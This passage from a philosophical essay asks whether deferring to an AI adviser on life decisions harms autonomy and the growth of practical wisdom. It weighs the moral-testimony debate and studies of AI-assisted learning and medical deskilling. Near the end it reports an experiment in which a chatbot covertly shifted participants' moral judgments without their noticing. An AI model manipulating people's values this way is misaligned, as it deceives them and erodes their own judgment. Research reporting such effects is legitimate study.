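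In *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), Andrea Westlund argues instead that a person governs herself if she is disposed to answer for her commitments when others fairly challenge them. She need not win the argument, but she must treat the challenge as hers to meet. A deferential wife fails this test if, when someone asks why she always puts her husband first, she can only report what he thinks. A woman who defends her submissive role with her own reasons, and takes objections to it seriously, can pass.

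By Westlund's test, the woman could follow her adviser and remain autonomous. If her father asks why she does what the software recommends, she can say that it has an excellent record and that she has often misjudged such things. If he asks whether that record shows that it takes account of how much he matters to her, she has to think about that too. Ignatius's Jesuit could defend his vow at length, as Ignatius does, but he has trained himself to look only for reasons in favour of his orders, so it is doubtful that he is open to challenge. Either of them could pass, though, without judging any particular recommendation or order on its merits. The test shows how deference can be autonomous, but the constitutive claim requires more than autonomy in Westlund's sense.

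The anthropologist Saba Mahmood questions whether autonomy is the right standard. For *Politics of Piety* (2005), she studied women in Cairo who met in mosques in the 1990s to teach one another Islamic doctrine and become more devout. For instance, they behaved modestly before they felt modest, hoping the feeling would follow. Mahmood argues that Western feminists tend to recognise agency only when women resist the norms they live under, and so overlook the skill and effort it takes to live up to those norms. She compares the women to a pianist who submits to years of painful practice under a teacher to play well.

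These women are poor counterexamples, because they used a great deal of practical judgment. They discussed what religious texts required of them in cities, offices and marriages that the texts do not describe. One woman, Abir, kept going to her lessons over her husband's objections and argued with him on religious grounds. But Mahmood does raise a difficulty for the constitutive claim. The women hoped to learn to respond rightly without having to think about it. If they succeeded, they would deliberate less and, by their own standards, live better.

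An Aristotelian can agree with much of this. A generous person doesn't agonise over whether to help a neighbour, and her quickness comes from a character she has helped to form. She still needs judgment in unfamiliar situations, such as when two duties conflict. So the constitutive claim is most plausible if it doesn't imply that more deliberation is always better.

### Sorting the cases

It helps to sort these lives by what happens to the person's judgment.

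| What happens to the judgment | Example | What the example shows |
|---|---|---|
| Used once, in a vow | A novice who thinks for a year, promises obedience and afterwards receives only orders that leave him nothing to work out | He chose his life, but he hardly exercises judgment while living it. |
| Used daily, in applying commands | A monk told to look after the guests | He exercises judgment towards ends that he did not set himself. |
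| Shared with others | A family that works out together who should care for a father | "One's own" judgment need not be solitary. |
| Given up | Abba John with his stick; Hill's wife, if she never forms a view of her own | This is the only kind of case that could refute the constitutive claim. |

In many of the obedient lives that people admire, the person uses judgment daily or shares it with others. Benedict calls discretion "the mother of virtues" and wants abbots to have plenty of it, so he is unlikely to have wanted his monks to lose theirs.

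The cases in which people really give up their judgment do not settle much. Hill's wife is happy, and a hedonist will say that this is enough. Someone who accepts the constitutive claim will say that she has missed something, and describing her further is unlikely to change either view. Abba John is a better candidate for someone who flourished without exercising his own judgment. Many people who read about him think there was something fine in his life, and it would be dogmatic to insist that he could not have flourished. But they are probably admiring his love and humility, and there is little reason to think these would have suffered if his superior had given him a garden to plan. So his case gives some reason to doubt that exercising judgment is necessary for flourishing, but little reason to doubt that it is one part of it.

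### Trusting a superior and following a device

A monk who obeys his abbot trusts him. *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), by the philosopher Annette Baier, distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. A monk could feel betrayed by his abbot, whereas people who rely on a clock are only let down when it stops. Benedict tells abbots that they will answer to God on judgment day for every soul in their care, and he requires them to adapt to each monk's character and to keep the Rule themselves. The company that sells the woman her software adviser may be liable if it goes badly wrong, but nobody there needs to know that she exists.

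Obeying a person can also be a way of giving. Benedict says that monks obey out of love, and he wants them to compete in obeying one another as well as the abbot. If the woman lets her father choose which evenings they spend together, she may be showing him that his wishes matter to her, but she doesn't show her adviser anything by accepting its recommendation.

These advantages are real, and they help explain why a life of obedience might be a good one. But they are goods of love, loyalty and belonging, and having them is different from exercising practical judgment. If a Jesuit and the woman both follow instructions without any view of their merits, neither is exercising practical judgment, though the Jesuit has more to make up for it. Whether someone obeys a superior or a device can therefore affect whether surrendering their judgment is worth it, but they surrender the same thing in either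 case.

Deferring to a person is not always better than deferring to software. A superior may enjoy being obeyed, and Benedict warns abbots not to act as though they could do whatever they liked. When the wife in Hill's example defers to her husband, she also treats his life as more important than hers. Deferring to software need not involve ranking anyone's life above one's own, and a person can usually stop without breaking a vow or ending a marriage. A software adviser could also begin by asking the wife what she would like to do, which the people around her might not have done for years.

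## Whether doubts about moral testimony extend to advice on one's own life

Monks obey for religious reasons that many people don't share. Over the past two decades, philosophers have studied a plainer kind of deference, in which someone simply takes another person's word about right and wrong. Fletcher (2016), in *Moral Testimony*, describes a man on holiday who has tickets to a boxing match and meets a friend on the way. She tells him the stadium is on 21st Street, so he heads there. Then she tells him that watching boxing is morally wrong, so he goes back to his hotel. Taking her word about the street seems sensible, but taking her word about boxing seems odd, even if she is equally reliable on both subjects.

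If taking someone's word about what would make one's own life better is as odd as taking their word about morality, the woman may have a reason not to defer to her AI adviser. But most of this debate is about morality, and philosophers' explanations of the oddness may not apply to what is good for her.

### Which kinds of reliance seem odd

People often rely on one another for help with moral questions, and most of this seems fine. Fletcher distinguishes pure from impure testimony. Impure testimony includes a fact that bears on the moral question, as when someone says that caged animals feel pain, or that capital punishment is wrong because it fails to deter. Pure testimony includes no such fact, as when someone says only that stealing is wrong.

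Even pure testimony causes no trouble if the listener relies on it indirectly. Suppose two friends agree that eating fish is wrong if fish feel pain, and one of them is an expert on animal pain. When she says that eating fish is wrong, the other can infer that fish feel pain and draw the moral conclusion himself. A person relies on testimony *directly* when he forms a judgment solely because someone else asserted it. The odd cases are both pure and direct. In an example Fletcher borrows from Sarah McGrath, a person knows all the relevant facts about the death penalty and, after careful thought, finds it permissible or can't decide. He then judges it impermissible just because someone else says so.

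Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, points out that deferring to one's past self can seem odd too. A man with amnesia who learns that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and learns that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would be strange for him to readopt the view for that reason, and suspicion of other people's motives can't explain why.

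People outside philosophy share some of the unease. Brick, in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, had 451 people in the United States read about Eleanor, who enjoys meat until a reliable friend says that eating it is wrong. Eleanor becomes a vegetarian in both versions of the story, but in one she thinks the matter through and agrees, while in the other she just believes her friend. Readers felt less positive about her when she deferred (an average of 2.86 on a five-point scale, against 3.60) and were much less inclined to say she was being true to herself (2.50 against 3.82).

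In a second study, Brick gave some readers a version in which Eleanor takes her friend's word about how to cook meat. They thought her somewhat less true to herself than if she had looked into it, but felt no worse about her. Brick was testing Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that people dislike moral deference because they value authenticity. The results support this, but Mogensen doubts that the ideal of authenticity survives scrutiny, so the unease may be mistaken even if it is widespread.

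### What might be wrong with deferring

Philip Nickel and Alison Hills think the problem with deferring is a lack of understanding. Someone who defers may acquire a true moral belief, but she doesn't grasp why it is true. For Hills, grasping this involves abilities such as explaining in one's own words why something is wrong and reaching the right conclusion about similar cases. Eleanor, for instance, might not know whether her friend's reasons also count against eating eggs. Hills adds that a person without understanding cannot perform morally worthy actions, which are right actions done for the right reasons. Aristotle similarly distinguishes acting justly from merely doing just acts.

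Howell thinks understanding is only part of what matters. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question correctly. One of its users, Urkel, has mastered ethical theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad and then works out the rest himself. He can justify his conclusions as well as anyone, yet he seems to lack something important. By contrast, Howell finds Ursula admirable. She is bad at explaining her reasons but reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it.

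He concludes that deference bypasses a person's character. A generous woman is disposed to give, feels good about giving and believes she should. If a man gives only because Google Morals recommends it, his gift shows a desire to do right, which is a virtue, but not generosity. His new belief may also fit badly with the rest of his character.

Fletcher's own explanation appeals to feelings such as anger, guilt and admiration, which respond to what a person notices in their object and can't be formed on command. Someone who hears only that Colin is admirable may believe it, but she won't admire him until she learns something about him. Fletcher suggests that moral judgments either consist partly of such feelings or are beliefs about when they are fitting. If so, a person who defers to someone else's moral judgment will either struggle to make that judgment herself or make it without the matching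 feelings. This would also explain why it is odd to call a painting beautiful because a critic says so when one isn't moved by it, but not odd to rely on someone else for the meaning of a Spanish word.

In *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, Fileva (2022) traces the unease about moral testimony to a commitment to certain collective moral practices. Fileva thinks the trouble lies in relying on *other people's* understanding or feelings, not in lacking one's own. People often trust their own intuitions about hard cases without understanding them, and few philosophers object. They can also judge that a distant calamity is terrible without feeling distraught.

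### Defences of deference

Paulina Sliwa argues that deferring to others on moral questions is no worse than deferring to them on other questions. As Fileva describes her view, deference looks bad when it reveals ignorance of something obvious. It would be alarming if an adult needed a friend to tell him that burning cats for fun is wrong, or that two plus two is four. Fileva replies that people may let someone else calculate a tip just to save themselves the trouble, but they expect one another to at least try to reason through a moral question. David Enoch accepts that there may be reasons not to defer, but thinks getting the answer right can matter more when the stakes are high, as in judging whether a war is just.

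Gopal Sreenivasan, in *A plea for moral deference*, goes further and argues that often there is no reason against deferring that needs to be outweighed. In his example, a man's poor cousin needs somewhere to stay during a job interview. The man could offer the floor of his tiny apartment, find a friend with more room, or pay for a hotel, and he has no idea whether generosity requires him to pay. He asks Gina, whom he knows to be a model of generosity, and she says it doesn't. He accepts her answer because she is reliable, without seeing why it is right.

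Sreenivasan agrees that it would be better if the man understood. But if the man has tried and can't, he can only defer, guess or do nothing. None of these will give him understanding, so the value of understanding gives him no reason to avoid deferring. If he could and should have worked out the answer, he deserves criticism for not doing so. But he would deserve the same criticism if he had guessed, so Sreenivasan concludes that there is no objection to deference as such.

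### From moral to prudential advice

Fletcher thinks the puzzle about moral testimony extends to judgments about a person's own good. An obvious objection is that people constantly defer to doctors about their own good. He answers that doctors and patients usually assume health is good for the patient, so the advice is about how to get it. Advice about which holiday to take or whether to join a gym generally works the same way. It would be much stranger for a patient to defer to her doctor on whether she would be better off sacrificing athletic achievement for some increase in health. Fletcher finds it equally strange to accept on someone's word that knowledge is not worth having for its own sake.

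The contrast seems right, though real consultations are less clear-cut. If a doctor says that two more marathons will probably ruin a runner's knee, the testimony is impure. "You'd be better off giving up running" is pure, but the runner may well take it as a sign that her knee is worse than she thought, and so rely on it indirectly. To defer in the way Fletcher finds strange, she would have to know exactly what running will do to her knee, still think the marathons worth it, and then change her mind only because the doctor disagreed, even though medical training doesn't make a doctor an authority on whether the marathons are worth the damage.

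The strangeness alone does not show that deferring would be bad for her. Hills's explanation would show this only if prudence had a counterpart to moral worth, and Fletcher doubts that it has one, or at least one that matters much. If a man eats well only because his wife does the cooking, his health benefits as much as if he had chosen the diet for good reasons.

A defender of the constitutive claim could reply that how to live is different from what to eat, and that living well includes choosing one's life for good reasons. But this reply more or less restates the constitutive claim, so it can't be evidence for it. Hills's explanation does apply to the moral part of the woman's decision, which is what she owes her father. Understanding why moving is right would also help her tell whether she should stay on when his health improves, but that is an instrumental reason to value understanding.

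Howell's explanation applies a little better to advice on one's own life, because people who manage their own lives well also have settled habits of feeling and judgment. A prudential Ursula would always end up in work that suits her without being able to say how, and nobody would urge her to get a theory. A prudential Urkel would know every theory of wellbeing but would have to ask an app whether friendship was worth having. His main trouble is that he has no feeling for friendship, and he would be no better off if he stopped asking. The woman already cares about her father, her friends and her work, so one act of deference would not put her in Urkel's position.

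Fletcher's explanation fits prudential advice best. He takes prudential judgments to be judgments about what it is correct to value. Suppose the adviser's record convinces the woman that being near her father would be better for her than her work, but she still cares more about the work. Her feelings would conflict with her judgment, perhaps every day, and that could make her miserable. Even a hedonist should count that misery against deferring. But the misery is an effect of deferring, so it doesn't support the constitutive claim. It might also fade as she spends time with her father, and an adviser that is good at prediction could estimate how likely that is.

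She may also be able to avoid the clash by acting on the advice without believing it, a distinction Howell draws. He might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming any view about whether it looks best. Similarly, the woman could move because the adviser is usually right and leave open whether moving is better for her. Fletcher's explanation concerns judgments, so it does not count against this. Yet someone who makes a large change in her life while suspending judgment about it seems, if anything, a clearer example of what worries defenders of the constitutive claim.

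Authenticity seems to matter even more in choosing where to live than in deciding whether to eat meat. But neither of Brick's studies covered such a choice, and onlookers' opinions of a person are weak evidence about how well her life is going. Fileva's explanation is the least likely to extend to the woman's own good, because collective moral practices don't obviously depend on how she weighs her career against her happiness.

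### What self-knowledge adds

Another possible explanation is that people know themselves better than others know them. Fletcher reports McGrath's observation that it is odd to defer to others about one's own mental states, since each person has privileged access to her own. Davia and Palmira (2015), in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, argue that moral deference seems suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to judge. Friends who advise the woman about her own good may be worse placed to judge than a peer, since they don't feel what she feels.

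She loses part of this advantage because the adviser is assumed to be better than she is at forecasting how satisfied she will be in five years. But it still depends heavily on what she tells it about her present feelings, although it might notice a pattern she has missed, just as a colleague might notice that she has been more cheerful since she changed teams. Neither introspection nor prediction can determine how much her later satisfaction should count against her father's needs.

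So self-knowledge gives her a good reason to correct the adviser when it misdescribes her, but little reason to trust her own forecasts over the adviser's. It also does not show that she is better than the adviser at deciding what matters, so if she should decide that herself, it must be for some other reason.

### Means and ends in the woman's decision

None of these arguments counts against taking the adviser's word about means. The woman can defer about how much care her father will need, which home-care agency is reliable, and how hard it will be to find similar work later. Even a bare recommendation to move can help her indirectly, because it might lead her to suspect that her father's health will decline faster than she had assumed, and to ask about it.

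Whether his last years should matter more in her life than her work is a question about ends. If she accepts an answer just because the adviser gave it, her reliance is pure and direct, like that of the man who gave up his boxing match.

Some of her questions are harder to classify. Suppose she already wants to be a good daughter and asks whether that means living nearby. Fletcher counts both advice about what an end consists in and advice about how to bring it about as advice about means. That seems too broad, because anyone who answers her question tells her a good deal about how to live.

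Howell's distinctions suit the case better. In what he calls derivative deference, an adviser applies values that the person already holds. In his example, a man's parents ask him whether they were good parents. The man believes both in honesty and in honouring one's parents, and asks a priest which should take priority. The priest serves as "a sort of moral calculator". In foundational deference, a person adopts a new value because the priest endorses it. Howell finds derivative deference somewhat troubling and foundational deference much more so. By this standard, the woman has less to worry about if the adviser works out what her own ideal of a good daughter requires than if it supplies the ideal.

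Sreenivasan's argument helps her if she has thought about the question for months and still can't answer it, because refusing the adviser's verdict would then gain her no understanding. She has also already used her judgment a good deal, which should partly satisfy someone who thinks exercising it is good in itself. If she hasn't tried to answer the question, the same person will say she has missed something, but she would also have missed it by tossing a coin. So the constitutive claim gives her a reason to try to decide for herself but no special reason to avoid software.

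The adviser's forecasts may not even narrow the woman's question about ends. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI cannot make rational decisions possible in transformative choices, where people can't know by themselves, even in principle, which option has the higher expected value. Caring for a dying parent may be such a choice, because it can change what a person cares about. The adviser might correctly predict that the woman will be glad she moved. But if she will be glad only because caring for her father has made her care less about her work, the forecast reflects the standards of a changed version of herself, and it is not obvious why she should adopt those standards now.

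### Which of her selves the adviser should follow

An adviser might avoid the problem about ends by taking all of them from the user. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, compares generic advisers, which come with a fixed creed such as utilitarianism or Stoicism, with personalised ones, which help people live better by their own lights. A personalised adviser would give the woman its best estimate of what she would tell herself if she were more like the person she wishes to be, and would never claim without qualification that she ought to move. Deferring to it would be derivative in Howell's sense.

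But people's values change, and so does who they wish to be. Lang calls the resulting difficulty the Anchoring Problem. An adviser can "drop anchor" and hold a user to the values she began with, though it may then ignore a real change of heart. Or it can "chase the horizon" and adjust to whatever she now says she values or hopes to become, in which case it may go along with every excuse.

Lang imagines an adviser that builds two models, one of the user as she is and one of the user as she hopes to be, and gives whatever advice seems most likely to narrow the gap. A lapsed vegetarian asks it whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser reminds him of his hope to give up meat, and he replies that this isn't who he is. The models may have been wrong about him from the start, he may have changed his mind, or he may still hold the ideal and be disowning it because the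 dish smells good, which would be a form of *akrasia*, or weakness of will.

The woman's adviser could easily face the same problem. Suppose that at thirty she said she hoped to become someone who puts family first, and the adviser now recommends the move partly for that reason. She replies that her work means more to her than it used to. She may have learned something about herself in the eleven years since, or she may be losing her nerve. Her earlier hope is a reason to go, and her present attachment to her work is a reason to stay. If she also hopes to become someone who does not sacrifice herself out of guilt, it is unclear what even the person she hopes to become would choose.

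Following the woman's thirty-year-old self without question would be a mistake. She would be deferring to a past self, which seemed odd in the case of Howell's amnesiac and seems even odder here because she remembers why she changed. But always following her latest statement would make the adviser useless whenever she was tempted to fool herself.

Lang's solution draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes weak-willed people as torn between a dominant outlook, which they endorse when they deliberate, and a subordinate one that still moves them. Lang thinks the adviser should support the dominant outlook by default, but not always, because the subordinate one may be right or may be the beginning of a new ideal. Huckleberry Finn, for example, helps Jim escape slavery while believing that he is doing wrong, and an adviser that held Huck to his considered principles would have made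 him worse.

Lang wants the adviser and the user to reason together. The adviser would ask what has changed and why, and would explain its own doubts. It would not veto her choice, but before revising its model of her, it would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden, large and poorly motivated change than for a small one. This is sensible when she changes her diet, but it may be too strict when a parent falls ill, which can change a person's priorities within hours, long before she can explain the change.

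The adviser's questions could also change what they are meant to discover. Lang acknowledges that a user who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept false claims about herself, which may then come true. If the adviser keeps asking the woman whether she is running away from her father, she may start to believe that she is.

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz (2025) raises the political worry that personalised advice turns structural injustices into challenges for individuals. The woman may hope to be a devoted daughter partly because people expect more of daughters than of sons, and she might not face the choice if her father could afford good care at home. An adviser that only helped her live up to her ideal would leave out both points.

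Queloz also objected, in an earlier exchange, that a personalised system tries to predict what the person herself must decide. Lang replies that this objection applies only to advisers that dictate an answer, and agrees that AI can help people carry the burden of deciding but should not relieve them of it. When the adviser asks the woman whether she still wants to be someone who puts family first, she may not know until she tries to answer. She may be making up her mind as she answers, and if so, there was no settled fact about her that the adviser could have followed instead of asking.

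## Learning practical wisdom when expert advice is always available

The woman can answer her adviser's questions about what she values because she has been making decisions, and living with them, for more than twenty years. Suppose she has a sixteen-year-old nephew who has had an AI adviser on his phone since he was ten. The growth claim, that people develop judgment by using it, matters far more for him because he is still acquiring the ability to judge, while hers is largely formed.

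### Experience and practice

In *Ethics* Book 2, chapter 1, Aristotle says that people acquire virtues as they acquire crafts, by practising them. They become builders by building, and just by doing just acts. But those who build badly become bad builders, and he says this is why crafts need teachers. So he doesn't think good guidance prevents learning. A child begins by doing what his parents tell him, which is more or less the fourth degree of reliance, adopting a recommendation without weighing it. If things go well, he later sees the point of what they told him.

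But parents eventually get tired of being asked, the child leaves home, and one day he has to decide something with nobody to consult. The nephew's adviser is always available, so the nephew may never have to decide alone unless he chooses to.

Aristotle doubts that the young can have practical wisdom, but he says in Book 6 that they can become good at mathematics, because it deals with abstractions and does not take years of experience. He adds that in subjects whose principles come from experience, the young can say the right words without being convinced of them. For example, the nephew may explain that caring for a sick parent is exhausting and still give that no weight when his aunt says she is tired.

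More information will not necessarily help someone become practically wise. In *The Intellectual Virtues*, a translation of part of Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives Thales and Anaxagoras as examples of learned men without practical wisdom, who knew remarkable things but not what was to their own advantage.

The philosopher Julia Annas develops the comparison with crafts in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), where she likens virtue to a practical skill such as playing the piano. She thinks people have to learn such a skill from others, but also have to want to understand what they are doing, to do it for themselves, and to improve. A beginner who copies her teacher must work out what in the teacher's playing is worth copying. Annas contrasts this with routine, such as driving the same way to work every day, which people can do for years without improving.

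On Annas's account, an adviser that gives reasons could be a teacher, because a learner who knows why something was right in one case can draw on that reason in the next. But on this account much also depends on the learner. If the nephew only wants this week's problem solved, he will learn little from even an excellent explanation.

### Which steps of learning survive

We can see more easily what the nephew might miss if we break learning from a decision into steps. Suppose he has exams coming, so he is thinking of leaving a band he plays in with three friends.

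1. He *notices* what matters, including that the drummer has nobody else to spend time with.
2. He *predicts* that his friends will be annoyed for a week.
3. He *commits* himself by telling them he is leaving.
4. He *bears the result*, which is that they don't speak to him for a month.
5. He *revises* his view. They would have forgiven him for leaving, he decides, but he should not have told them by text message.

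The five steps are a working division. Each degree of reliance leaves him with some of them.

| Degree of reliance | Steps the nephew still takes |
|---|---|
| 1. Taking information | He notices, commits, bears the result and revises. The adviser does most of the predicting. |
| 2. Taking options with reasons | He commits, bears the result and revises. The adviser also does much of the noticing. |
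| 3. Weighing a recommendation | He commits, bears the result and revises. He also notices and predicts if he forms his own view before reading the recommendation. |
| 4. Adopting it unweighed | He bears the result, but has no view of his own to revise except his trust in the adviser. |
| 5. Letting the adviser act unasked | He bears the result, which may be how he learns that there was a decision. |

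He lives with the result however much he relies on the adviser, but he learns much less from it if he expected nothing in particular. If he left the band because the adviser recommended it, a month of silence will be just as unpleasant, but it won't correct any belief he had about his friends.

An adviser could also improve some of these steps. People often misremember what they expected, so the nephew might learn more if the adviser showed him a record of his predictions a month later. The adviser could also tell him how similar quarrels usually go, which he could otherwise learn only by having several. So how much he relies on the adviser matters less than whether he has formed a view that he can correct once he sees the result.

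### Whether AI erodes practical wisdom

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman fear that AI will erode practical wisdom. Yang argues in a 2026 reply, *Against Moral Deference*, that their worry would remain even if AI were technically perfect. They accept that software may come to make fairer decisions than people. But they agree with Aristotle that people become good by making many particular judgments, such as whom to hire, whether to approve a loan, or how much to give to a charity. Many people get much of their practice at work, where software is taking over such judgments. Eisikovits and Feldman think people will lose the habit, and that the loss could spread from their jobs to their private lives.

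They compare this with the case of Lois Forer, a Pennsylvania judge. A man who had lost his job and panicked about feeding his family robbed a cab driver with a toy gun, and Forer gave him less than the minimum sentence. When a higher court insisted on the minimum, she imposed it and then resigned. Her case doesn't show that rules erode judgment, since she could evidently judge as well as ever. She minded no longer being allowed to use her judgment, so her case supports the constitutive claim better than the growth claim.

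The idea that the loss could spread also raises a problem for the argument. If practice at work keeps up a person's judgment at home, practice at home should help keep it up too, and people will still have children, neighbours and quarrels after software has taken over the loan applications. If practice does not carry over, losing it at work will make people worse only at their work. Eisikovits and Feldman therefore need to show that people would get too little practice overall. They doubt that people with more leisure would use it to exercise judgment, and think many would become passive, which is possible but hard to know in advance.

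One reply to them is that people can listen to a superior adviser without simply deferring to it. The nephew would first work out what he thinks, then read the recommendation and try to understand its reasoning. Where the two differed, he would look for his mistake, though he would tend to follow the adviser when it was clearly better placed to know. Chess players study in much this way when they choose a move before checking it against a computer.

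This would preserve most of the steps of learning. The nephew would act on his own first view less often, because he would often follow the adviser instead, but he would still have a view that the result could correct. A more practical problem is that he would have to do all this work when a good answer is one tap away. Chess players in the same position do the work because they want to get better at chess.

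Yang argues that people have a strong incentive to make the final decision themselves, because they can't pass moral responsibility to an artificial adviser. The adviser can't be morally responsible for what it recommends, since it lacks the moral perception to see what matters in a particular situation. Yang thinks that if people keep making the final decision, advisers can help them become wiser by taking over tiring lower-order tasks and by giving them something to learn from when the adviser's judgment differs from their own.

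The incentive seems weaker than Yang supposes. People often put off or pass on decisions even when they know they will be blamed, and if a choice mainly affects the nephew, there may be nobody to blame him. It is also hard to say which tasks are lower-order. The nephew would find out about the drummer by listing everyone the decision affects, which looks like clerical work. If artificial advisers lack moral perception, noticing is the step he should be least willing to hand to them.

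### Experiments on students

In the best-known experiment on learning with AI, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics in the autumn of 2023 (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). The trial was randomised and covered about fifty classrooms in the ninth, tenth and eleventh grades, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. It ran over four ninety-minute sessions on topics that made up about 15% of the course.

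One group practised with GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A second used GPT Tutor, which gave hints but not the answer, and a third practised without AI. All three groups then took a test without AI.

| Group | Practice, compared with no AI | Later test without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

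Bastani and colleagues think students used GPT Base as a "crutch". The comparison with GPT Tutor supports this, because students whose equally capable model withheld the answers did not fall behind. But as KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* points out, the students with the tutor did no better on the test than those without AI. They had got more than twice as many practice problems right. The safeguards mostly prevented harm, and the trial gives no sign that they improved students' mathematics more than ordinary practice did.

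How well students did with help was therefore a poor guide to what they had learned. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that those who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. If judgment about life works the same way, the nephew could make a series of good decisions with his adviser and wrongly conclude that he had developed good judgment himself.

Liu, Christian and colleagues found similar evidence in the experiments reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026). They randomly assigned 354 people to solve fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which would supply a solution if they typed "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three further problems. People who had used it did worse and skipped more problems, although they knew there was no penalty for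 a wrong answer. Because the session was short, it seems more likely that people became less willing to struggle than that they lost their knowledge of fractions. This effect might pass quickly, but it could matter a good deal for someone who had never been used to struggling.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles and a simulated assistant. When asking for help cost less, people asked more often, and those who asked did worse once the assistant was gone. Some of them may already have been worse at puzzles. But in a statistical model of their ability, how often people asked seemed to matter less than how much they still reasoned for themselves. This fits the idea that the nephew could consult his adviser often and still learn, as long as he kept thinking.

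Other studies of students are more encouraging. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Kestin and colleagues in which AI tutoring outperformed active learning in class. In *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, an AI mentor that was not allowed to give answers helped disadvantaged students regulate their own learning. Regulating one's own learning is closer to practical judgment than algebra is, since it includes deciding what to do next and sticking to it. So AI help does not always harm learning, and much depends on whether it replaces the learner's own thinking.

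### Experts who may have lost an eye for it

The nephew may never acquire the ability, but an expert might lose one she already has. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

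The centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a difference of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

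The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and less motivated without it. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, mentions a possible mechanism from an earlier experiment, in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the screen when the software was helping.

However, the study was observational, and there are several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period. The doctors may have been more rushed, but nobody recorded how long they took to withdraw the instrument, which is when they usually look for growths. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. *Faster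 AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a paper on AI and human judgment, adds that other measures, such as the number of advanced growths per patient, did not significantly decline, which would be surprising if the doctors had really lost skill.

When the doctors used the software, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Perhaps using the software made the doctors worse at finding adenomas, and its help made up for only half of that loss. But something else that winter, such as a different mix of patients, could have lowered detection both with and without the software.

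A larger study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a single centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors examined half of these patients without the software. In those examinations, doctors who had started with high detection rates maintained them, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. This study was also observational, but its length makes it serious evidence against the decline reported over three months in Poland.

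Neither study covered beginners, since the Polish doctors were all experienced and the longer study left out examinations by novices. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at American veterans' hospitals that received such devices, while it fell slightly at the others. An editorial on that study warned that trainees could come to depend on the software, which would hide their lack of skill until someone took it away. That is very close to the worry about the nephew, but an editorial isn't evidence that this happens.

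### From mathematics and polyps to life decisions

Mathematics is very different from practical wisdom, and Aristotle used it as his example of what the young can learn without becoming practically wise. Students in the Turkish trial did many similar problems, each with a right answer, and a teacher could mark their work the same day. The woman will decide only once whether to move for her father, and nobody can show her how the other choice would have turned out.

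Looking for polyps is closer to practical wisdom in one respect, because it depends on noticing particulars that experienced doctors see and beginners miss. A daughter who can tell from her father's voice that he isn't eating has a somewhat similar ability. If constant prompting really made doctors worse at noticing polyps, it might make her worse at noticing such signs too. But a laboratory can check whether a growth was an adenoma, and the doctor, like a student with a page of fractions, doesn't have to work out which ends matter, because his aim is fixed before he starts.

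Some of these differences weaken the learning argument and others strengthen it. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in 2009 that people acquire skilled intuition only in a regular environment with adequate opportunity to learn. Large life decisions are rare, and their results are slow and ambiguous, so people may lose little practice by deferring on them. Smaller decisions about friends, money and time are far more frequent, so the nephew probably has more to lose by handing those over. A loss of judgment would also be harder to detect than a loss of skill in algebra, because no exam tests judgment.

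Research on moral judgment is even less direct. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) finds that writing on "moral deskilling", the weakening of moral abilities through technology, consists mostly of conceptual and narrative reviews. It mentions one classroom study, which was not a full experiment and had a modest result.

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments and another four with a control chatbot. The first chatbot moved people towards stricter or more lenient views, as instructed, and the effect was larger two weeks later. The control had no effect. People did not realise that the first chatbot was trying to persuade them.

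The experiment was small, with 53 people, and it measured influence rather than ability. But it bears on the hope that people will learn from disagreeing with an adviser. The chatbot could shift people's opinions in either direction, so the fact that they changed their minds isn't evidence that they were judging better. If the nephew comes to agree with his adviser, he may have learned from it or only absorbed its views, and he might not be able to tell which.

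### What lost skill would cost

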